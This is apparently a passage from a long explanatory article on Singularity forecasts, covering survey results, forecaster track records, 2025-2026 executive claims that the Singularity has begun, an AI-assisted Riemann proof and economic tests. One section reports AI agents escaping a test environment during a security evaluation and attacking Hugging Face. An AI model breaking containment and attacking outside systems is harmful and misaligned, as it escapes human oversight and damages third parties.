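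Changing the definition had an even larger effect. The same survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. This is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They pointed out that the people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. If so, it isn't clear which date better reflects what respondents believe.

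The XPT participants were inconsistent in the same way. About 36% of the experts gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070. Yet when the institute asked whether AGI would arise within fifty years, by the end of 2072, about 61% agreed, a difference that two extra years can't explain. The experts also gave a 45.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would say by 2050 that AGI existed. That is nearly twice the chance they gave to AGI by 2070, although only 12 to 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom. They may have thought he would use a weaker definition than the institute's.

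Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Given the same question and the same deadline, XPT experts and superforecasters gave forecasts 14 years apart, and in 2016 the forecasts of Asian and North American researchers differed by 44 years. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who find AI exciting or alarming may be over-represented. Conference surveys reach the people who know most about current systems, but those people also have careers invested in the systems and are not experts in forecasting.

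Some of the change in forecast dates is a response to real developments in AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, although the question stayed the same. The later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the four new venues held similar views to the rest, so the larger sample doesn't explain the shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and many researchers seem to have changed their minds after seeing what it could do.

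Superforecasters appear to have changed their forecasts even more. In 2022 their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', and in 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier. But the 2026 dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive could still give an early date.

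## How well have Singularity forecasts held up?

Every well-known Singularity forecast that has come due has failed, unless one accepts the recent claims that the Singularity has already begun. The best-known dates stood like this in December 2026:

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | before 2001 | failed |
| Yudkowsky, around 2000 | Singularity | 2005 to 2020 | failed, after he had disowned it |
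| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | machine that passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | merger of people and machines | 2045 | open |

Von Foerster's forecast for 2026 also failed, though it was about population. Good had said only that his machine was more likely than not, and anyone who makes many such forecasts should expect some to be wrong. Yudkowsky's error mattered more because he was building an organisation around his dates, but he withdrew them years before the forecast period ended.

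Until the Singularity happens, every forecast of it that has come due is wrong, and nobody can be sure which forecasts are too late. The table would therefore look much the same even if a superhuman machine were going to appear in 2028. The failed forecasts show that some people expected the Singularity too soon, but they are little help in judging the dates that remain. Researchers have learned more by studying how forecasters choose their dates and by scoring smaller predictions that have come due.

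### Do people choose dates within their own lifetimes?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched. The roboticist Rodney Brooks retold the story, and in 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, generalised it into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. The law, which he named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the predictor could live to see.

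Maes's data no longer exist, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, so nobody can check how many people were on her list or how closely the dates matched. Kelly's own small search for Singularity forecasts supported only a much weaker claim, that many people expect the event within their lifetimes. That isn't surprising, since a thirty-year-old can expect to live another fifty years and most popular dates fall within that time.

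Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stronger version. Their database had 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each predictor's death, nine or ten would have fallen in that range by chance.

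If the law holds, older people should also predict a much shorter wait for human-level AI. Someone who expects to live to 80 would predict a wait of about fifty years at age thirty and about ten at age seventy. But in an edited version of the same data, AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between age and the predicted wait.

Both tests are about human-level AI, though, while Maes's list was about uploading minds. AI Impacts points out that the law supposedly works through the hope of escaping death, so it should affect forecasts of uploading or the Singularity far more than forecasts of a machine that can do a person's job. So the law could be true of some Singularitarians even if it is false for AI forecasts in general.

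### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

Another common suspicion is that forecasters always predict AI will arrive in about twenty years. A date that close makes the work seem worth funding now, but it is far enough away that few people will remember the forecast when it fails.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting human-level AI and seemed to be repeating old mistakes.

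Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. People develop good judgement on tasks they repeat often with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets almost no feedback until the twenty years are over. They also distinguished between grind and insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large amount of ordinary engineering will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, because the proof needs an idea nobody has had yet. A forecast based on the falling price of computers treats AI as grind, so it works only if no major new ideas are needed, and many forecasters never argued for that assumption.

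The evidence that forecasts cluster 15 to 25 years ahead is weaker than it first appears. *AI timeline predictions*, an early write-up of the data, started with the popular stereotype of 20 to 30 years, found that it didn't fit well, and then noted that 15 to 25 years would fit well. Almost any set of dates has some ten-year stretch that is more crowded than the rest, and a range chosen after seeing the graph is likely to be that one.

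The comparison between experts and laymen has a worse problem. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread the column in their own spreadsheet that recorded how each prediction was justified, and they agreed. The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laymen who relied on experts, so an expert who used a model went into the non-expert group. Kurzweil, Good and several others appeared in both groups, so the paper sometimes compared people with themselves.

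After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and some of the groups contain only a handful of people, but laymen seem less likely to predict a date 10 to 25 years away than people who work on AGI or write about the future for a living.

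People who publicly predict when AI will arrive also seem to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries. Its comparison with surveys of similar groups suggests a gap of about a decade. People who expect AI next century have less reason to announce a date. The movement's famous dates are all public statements, so they probably give the impression that informed people expect AI sooner than they do.

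(The cleaned data also contain a 2046. It is the average of the predictions as Armstrong and Sotala coded them, up from 2040 before the cleaning. A few extremely late dates have a large influence on the average, and the median was 2030 both before and after.)

### How often has Kurzweil been right?

Kurzweil's main dates have not yet passed, but his many shorter-range predictions have become a standard test case. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of its five cases.

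Kurzweil claims to have been right 86% of the time. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several well-known futurists, quotes a breakdown by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in which 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found that 7% were correct.

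Volunteers from the LessWrong forum got results between these extremes. Letters from Prometheus reports that in late 2012 they scored 172 claims Kurzweil made in 1999 about the following ten years, and in 2020 they scored 105 claims he made in 1999 about 2019.

| Scorer | Predictions | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, quoted by Luu | 147 since the 1990s | 86% | not given |
| LessWrong, 2012 (Letters from Prometheus) | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
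| LessWrong, 2020 (Letters from Prometheus) | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

The scores differ partly because the scorers used different lists of predictions and partly because they applied different rules. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 computer memories with spinning discs, such as hard drives, would be "on their way out". In 2009 most new computers still had a hard drive, so a scorer who thinks the phrase means hard drives should have become uncommon will mark it false. Some laptops already had solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, so a scorer who only requires the replacement to have begun will mark it true. A third scorer might allow another ten years and find that Kurzweil was right about laptops but not about data centres, which still use huge numbers of hard drives. A fourth might call the phrase too vague to score.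 Letters from Prometheus gives this prediction as an example of how concrete Kurzweil's claims were, but all four verdicts seem defensible.

The verdict on Kurzweil's record depends most on whether predictions that came true late get credit. Many of his predictions for 2009 that were false in 2012 had come true by 2020, and Letters from Prometheus concludes that he was usually right about the direction and too optimistic about the pace. That is a real achievement in predicting which gadgets people will eventually buy. It is much less help in judging his 2045 forecast, because nearly everyone in the movement expects the same direction and his forecast is distinctive for its pace. His accuracy also fell from 42% to 24% when the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty, and the 2045 forecast, made in 2005, had a horizon of forty years.

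Some of Kurzweil's predictions fail under any reasonable rule. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that by 2011 they would be gaining more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, so Kurzweil's starting figure was already too high. By 2016 he had moved the date for this "longevity escape velocity" to 2029.

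Luu's 7% for Kurzweil is a percentage of correct predictions, a measure that favors caution. His highest score, 100%, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly looked for people making rash predictions and bet against them. Someone who predicts every year that the Singularity won't happen the next year also has a perfect record so far, and will lose it only when the Singularity happens. A fairer test would ask Kurzweil and his rivals for probabilities on the same questions, but nobody did that in 1999.

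### Errors in the other direction

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, can help show that a forecast is too late even before the event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about benchmark results as well as AGI, and says recent performance suggests that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI researchers also seem to think their earlier forecasts were too late, since their median date for HLMI has moved much earlier.

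Some of the largest surprises have come in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 2026. Mathematicians need time to check the second claim, but few people in 2023 would have expected to be discussing it three years later.

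A single wrong input can make a forecast too late. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, compared the computing needed to train a transformative AI system with biological quantities, such as the computing a brain does, to estimate when training one would become affordable. One of its inputs was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's published source for this rate was "woefully low", and that her forecast would have been much too late even if she had rounded the rate up. Over twelve years, the computing needed would fall 16-fold if it halved every three years, but about 4,000-fold if it halved every year.

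A comment thread is weak evidence, and calling the forecast "too late" assumes that transformative AI is now close, which is the point in dispute. Benchmarks need the same caution, because an expert who underestimated next year's exam scores may also have put AGI too late, but she may instead have misjudged how much exam scores have to do with AGI.

### Is the Singularity always twenty years away?

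In his post "The Singularity has been postponed" (19 October 2026), Quiggin made a joke about fusion power, implying that the date keeps receding. He also reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which first appeared on the blog Crooked Timber as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He had already reprinted it once, in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), where he saw little need to change it.

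Quiggin's review is about economics and doesn't argue for twenty years or any other date. He was unimpressed by Kurzweil's claims for biotechnology and nanotechnology, and noted that technical progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation before, often at lower speeds. He took only Moore's law seriously, and asked what would happen to the rest of the economy as computing became almost free.

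His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people use twice as much and spend the same. At 1.5 they use about 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more, and at 0.5 they use 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

When prices keep halving, these differences compound. With an elasticity above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth speeds up towards that of the computer industry. Quiggin's example was communications, where he estimated that technical progress ran at 4 or 5% a year for decades, then rose to 70% after digitisation around 1990. With an elasticity below 1, computing shrinks to a trivial share of spending and growth elsewhere continues as usual. The economy keeps growing at the familiar 3% or so only if the value is very close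 to 1, a balance economists call a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the true value was slightly above 1.

He also gave a reason why it might stay close to 1. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computing required, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only linear improvement. (He called such problems "polynomial", and a commenter pointed out that he meant exponential.) If most valuable problems are like this, cheap computing won't transform the economy. Vinge's half-serious law about software implies the same conclusion.

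Quiggin's argument is less dismissive than his title. He thought the Singularity was best treated as science fiction, but he didn't rule out a period of extraordinary growth, and he thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for. Six weeks after announcing the postponement, he described two possible outcomes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). Superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others largely unaffected. He found the second "a bit more plausible", and added that "no one can tell for sure".

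The joke about twenty years is a separate claim, and it holds up fairly well for predictions made up to the early 2010s. AI Impacts found that people predicting before 2000 and people predicting later both put human-level AI a similar number of years away. If the predicted dates had stayed fixed, the later group should have put it fewer years away. This is only modest support, since most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. Kurzweil's date for escaping old age also moved later.

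Since then the pattern has broken down. AI researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 16 years away in the survey published in 2026. The expected wait shrank by 29 years in about a decade, whereas the wait for fusion in the joke never shrinks. Some serious forecasters still give dates about twenty years off. FRI's superforecasters have a median of 2047 for AGI, but those in its 2022 tournament had given 2060 for a system that was probably easier to build. The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives 2050, but only as the latest date by which superintelligence should be feasible.

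Individual forecasters do sometimes push their dates back. Newspapers reported that members of the AI Futures Project had done so after publishing *AI 2027*, and the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo (2026) writes that the group tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. Frequent revisions will produce more headlines about dates moving later or earlier, but they also give forecasters some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing.

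Vinge and Kurzweil did not postpone their dates. Vinge's latest date, 2030, was 37 years away when he published it and is now four years away, and Kurzweil's 2029 has gone from thirty years away to three. The median date in the old database of predictions is also 2030, so about half of those predictions will have come due by the end of that year.

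## Who says the Singularity has already begun, and on what evidence?

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is still nineteen years away, but since June 2025 several technology executives have said that it has begun or is about to. Their main declarations were these:

| Date | Speaker | Place | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." |
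| 4 January 2026 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | X | "We have entered the Singularity." |
| 19 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind | Google's developer conference | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | *Relentless* podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| late July 2026 | Musk | X | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." |
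| 19 August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | letter to investors | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic | lecture at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok | "The singularity is here" |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | X | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" |

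Clark gave a usable definition and the Collisons named the trend they meant, but Altman and Musk mostly didn't explain what they meant. The best evidence for any of these claims is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but all except the last claim were made before the proof appeared.

### What Altman and Musk meant

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can get back out. Altman used the image in *The Gentle Singularity* without defining the Singularity, but he described gradual change, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress is "one smooth curve". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a way to reconcile a boundary with gradual change. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same as before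 to the person who crosses the horizon. That would make Altman's claim consistent, but people couldn't check it at the time, because nothing they noticed would count for or against it.

Altman called researchers' use of AI to develop better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that it wasn't the same as a system updating its own code unaided. His evidence was scientists' own estimates that AI had made them two or three times as productive.

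Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, found some support for Altman in an experiment called the Darwin Gödel Machine. Researchers gave a standard coding exam to an agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent read the logs of its own attempt and proposed one change to its own code. The researchers then tested the new version and repeated the cycle. After 80 generations, the score had risen from 20% to 50%. The self-improvement was limited because the agent rewrote the program around the language model but didn't change the model itself. The first and last scores also can't show whether the gains were speeding up or slowing down, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

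Altman added no definition in his podcast remark a year later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but that is the reporter's explanation. Altman talked about how it felt to reach a moment that he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way".

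On a podcast in January, Musk called the Singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and LaPresse (2026) summarises his view as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. This mixes Vinge's sense of the word with Good's. By the end of the month he was more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that when AI agents began posting messages to one another on a social network called Moltbook, he described it as "Just the very early stages of the singularity". He added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, a standard by which almost any future would count as an early stage.

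His July post replied to someone's list of recent AI advances, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The fuller wording in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes AI as "superhuman at many things", which falls well short of Good's definition. Computers have been superhuman at chess since the 1990s. In November Musk claimed outright that AI had reached superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he didn't say which model had reached that level or offer specific evidence, though he was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis.

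### Foothills, new firms and faster science

Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that Google had debated whether to end its presentation with his phrase, and that to him the Singularity "means the era that we're in". Taken literally, this definition makes his statement true whatever happens. He was clearer at Stanford in June, where he said people would realise ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Foothills come before the mountain, so he was forecasting a Singularity rather than announcing one. His evidence also suits a forecast: agents were starting to be useful, AI coding was beginning to work properly, and some areas of science and mathematics were speeding up.

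The Collisons used the word "singularity" half-jokingly before they put it in a letter to shareholders. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalls opening the company's event the day before by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity", which would be 29 April. In the letter, which FT Alphaville quotes at length, the founders call the term "fuzzy" and say they had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. They are using the word in a fifth sense, to mean a break in an economic trend, which doesn't require machines to surpass humans.

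*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that since January the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service had more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe were up 50% on the year before. The typical new customer was also earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. Some of this growth may be business that Stripe won from competitors. National figures show smaller changes, with a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. They suggest that AI has made it easier to run a company alone. Gizmodo objected that new firms were the only meaningful evidence in the letter, and a rise in new firms is far short of an intelligence explosion.

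Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, gave the clearest definition of any of the speakers. He described the Singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up, and he quoted Vinge's 1993 paper in support. He also offered the widest evidence:

- Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.
- AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, often supplying the central idea.
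- Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find new drug candidates.
- AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely.

This evidence supports the claim that AI now contributes to research, but it doesn't yet show that science as a whole has sped up. Clark expected that acceleration "in the coming years". By his own definition, most of the Singularity is still ahead, which fits his description of the present as its "early stages" better than "The singularity is here". The passage he quoted from Vinge also begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, but in most of Clark's examples, people drive it with AI's help.

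In the same lecture, Clark described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). That is just over 9% a year, which would be astonishing for a rich country, although China's economy grew about that fast for three decades. Investors don't seem to expect it, since real interest rates are far below what such growth would imply, as Fortune (2026) reports.

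### Why Jensen Huang said both yes and no

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AI had already reached AGI. But that summer, according to The Week, he dismissed talk of a Singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", and he told Axios (2026) that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence its AI policy.

The two positions are compatible, because AGI can exist without a Singularity. Huang was also using a modest standard for AGI. GameRevolution's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang breaks silence on human-like AI, 'AGI'* reports that when Fridman asked whether AI could run a whole company, Huang thought it possible but put the chance of AI agents building Nvidia at 0%. An AI that really matched people should have a better chance of doing so.

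### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive results are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, which address more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and those zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is far too long for any person to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step.

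The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. The library already had a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the reasoning. Comparing the statements matters because a mistake in the code's statement could make it a valid proof of an easier theorem. Rubinstein also ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

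The proof is almost certainly correct, but Lean's check doesn't show how much of it Claude found. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's account. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

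If that account is right, this is a small example of what Clark described, a machine producing science faster than people can absorb it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. The proof shows that AI can do exceptional intellectual work in at least one field, which Good's argument depends on, but it doesn't show whether AI can do equally exceptional work in AI research and design better machines.

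### Agents that left their tests

Musk also cited cases of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems. In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, agents escaped a closed test environment during a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed poor configuration and saw no sign of a tipping point. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he said the companies had failed to isolate the test properly, though British health and financial bodies had managed such isolation for years. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents hadn't set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves. They were trying to complete a task people had given them,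 and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Both men seem right that the break-in wasn't a Singularity, because it isn't evidence of machines improving machines. But Crowcroft's explanation is incomplete. Poor configuration left a way out, but the agents still had to be capable enough to find and use it.

### Do the objections still hold?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, replied to the July declarations within days. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. That was a little unfair to Musk, who had at least described it in January. Clark has since defined it, but the complaint is still fair about Altman.

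Marcus then tried several meanings of the term and argued that the claim failed on each. Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers, which hadn't happened by July and still hasn't. Marcus also didn't think the future had become impossible to foresee. He argued that people still controlled AI because they could shut it off, and added that greed was the main reason they didn't.

Marcus's case against a Singularity in Good's sense is weaker now than it was in July. He called the idea that AI had reached that point "laughable", and said it could do at most two of the ten tasks he had listed for a bet. One of the ten is making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't eligible for a Nobel, but it is an achievement of that rank, so a reasonable judge might count it as a third. Three out of ten would still be far from everything, so Marcus's conclusion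 holds, although his dismissive tone is no longer justified.

He also argued that companies wouldn't be rehiring people if the Singularity had arrived. This is a good argument against the claim that an age of abundance has begun, but a weaker one against the claim that Good's intelligence explosion has, because, as Axios notes, even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

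Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made a mathematical objection in the Live Science article. An exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. A quantity that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago. Someone could have said the same in 1990 or could say it in 2050, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. Altman's 2025 essay says almost the same thing about the curve. No result from 2026 affects Seth's argument, which would fail only if growth were faster than exponential, and a single achievement can't show that.

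Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that today's systems can't make themselves smarter. Developers train a language model and then fix its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Bostrom, who sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, makes a similar point about learning by comparing current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

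This is true, but it matters less than Riemer and Peter suggest. The machine Good described could design a better one without changing itself. A model with fixed weights can write code and generate training data for its successor, and Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already do both. Their stronger point is that people start and direct each round. Axios likewise reported in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing. If AI takes over those jobs, fixed weights won't prevent an intelligence explosion.

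Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" human intelligence, because no single scale measures both. This is a good objection to vague claims that AI is now smarter than people, but not to Good's definition, which doesn't depend on such a scale. A machine that beat the best person at each activity separately would meet his definition, even if nobody could combine the results into one score.

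No machine is close to doing that in every area. When Musk announced superintelligence in November, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Seth had said earlier, more generally, that a Singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". Good might not have required his machine to drive, since driving isn't purely intellectual, but Musk's word "unequivocal" leaves his claim open to this kind of counterexample.

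Crowcroft's other argument has held up less well. He said that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked flint, and that programmers have done so since the first compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. But a compiler follows rules that people wrote, and Claude seems to have supplied mathematics that its user had not yet mastered. Crowcroft did accept that AI was slowly starting to do more of the work of improving AI.

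### Who gains from the claim?

Nearly everyone making these declarations had a commercial interest in them. Musk's January podcast came out as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) described his claims about AI as a distraction from Tesla's falling sales and noted that he had predicted AGI by 2025. The Collisons told investors that private ownership suited such a consequential moment, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interpreted to mean that Stripe wouldn't go public soon. Stripe also gains customers when more people start companies.

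The sceptics have interests too. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that in September Huang accused the cybersecurity industry of stoking fears about AI to create demand for new products. He may be right, but he sells the chips that AI runs on, and public alarm could lead governments to slow his customers down. Marcus has a bet on what AI can do.

Altman's and Musk's declarations mostly came without evidence, and a speaker's stake in such a claim is a good reason to give it little weight. But that stake doesn't show that the claim is false. Alpöge found his proof just as Anthropic was preparing its stock-market debut, and he had to ask the company's chief executive whether he could announce it. Anthropic had a very strong motive to exaggerate, but Alpöge published something that strangers could run on their own computers, and the proof held up.

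## What could be measured to show that a Singularity is under way?

Strangers could check Alpöge's proof within a day because mathematicians had already agreed on the exact statement he had to prove. There is no such agreed statement for the Singularity, and each of the four senses of the word requires a different observation.

Kurzweil's merger of people and computers would be the easiest to recognise. Surveys could count people with computers linked to their brains, and psychologists could test whether those people can do things nobody can do unaided. If nearly everyone still has an unaltered brain at the end of 2045, Kurzweil's forecast will have failed, however capable the machines are by then.

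Measurements can disprove a forecast of a Singularity in the mathematical sense but cannot confirm it, because no instrument can measure an infinite value. Before the predicted date, data can at most fit the forecast curve, as world population fitted von Foerster's for decades. If the date passes and the quantity is still finite, the forecast was wrong.

Nobody can test Vinge's sense of the Singularity, change "too fast to foresee", as he stated it, because it doesn't specify who is trying to foresee what, or how far ahead. A testable version could use forecasters' scores, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If good forecasters' scores on technology one year ahead worsened from 0.15 to 0.25 and stayed there, while their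 scores on elections didn't change, that would be evidence for something like Vinge's horizon. Underestimating AI progress by a similar amount every year would not be such evidence, because forecasters could correct for it.

The runaway Good described requires AI progress to keep speeding up even when companies stop adding researchers and chips. If progress fades whenever they stop, even with AI doing all the research, Good was wrong. A few companies hold most of the relevant data, so economists have looked for signs of a runaway in public statistics.

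### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, worked out how an approaching Singularity should affect national accounts. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) defines the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, which doubles output in less than four years. His model has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves at a fast and constant rate.

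The outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace labour with information capital, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a 1% fall in the relative price of computing makes businesses increase their use of computing, relative to labour, by more than 1%. Computing then takes a growing share of costs until the economy consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour takes a growing share of costs and constrains the economy, so growth per person falls towards zero.

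Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation never changed. In his equations, once nearly all income goes to capital, the growth that comes from investment rises by 10% a year, so it doubles about every seven years. Growth stays finite on every date, so this isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense. Wages also grew by 200% a year in year 80, because output had become enormous, though labour received only a tiny share of it.

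He then compared the model's predictions with American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Measure | Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | above 1 | about 1 (ambiguous) |
| Productivity growth | rising | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | rising | up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
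| Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising towards 100% | rising, but far from dominant |
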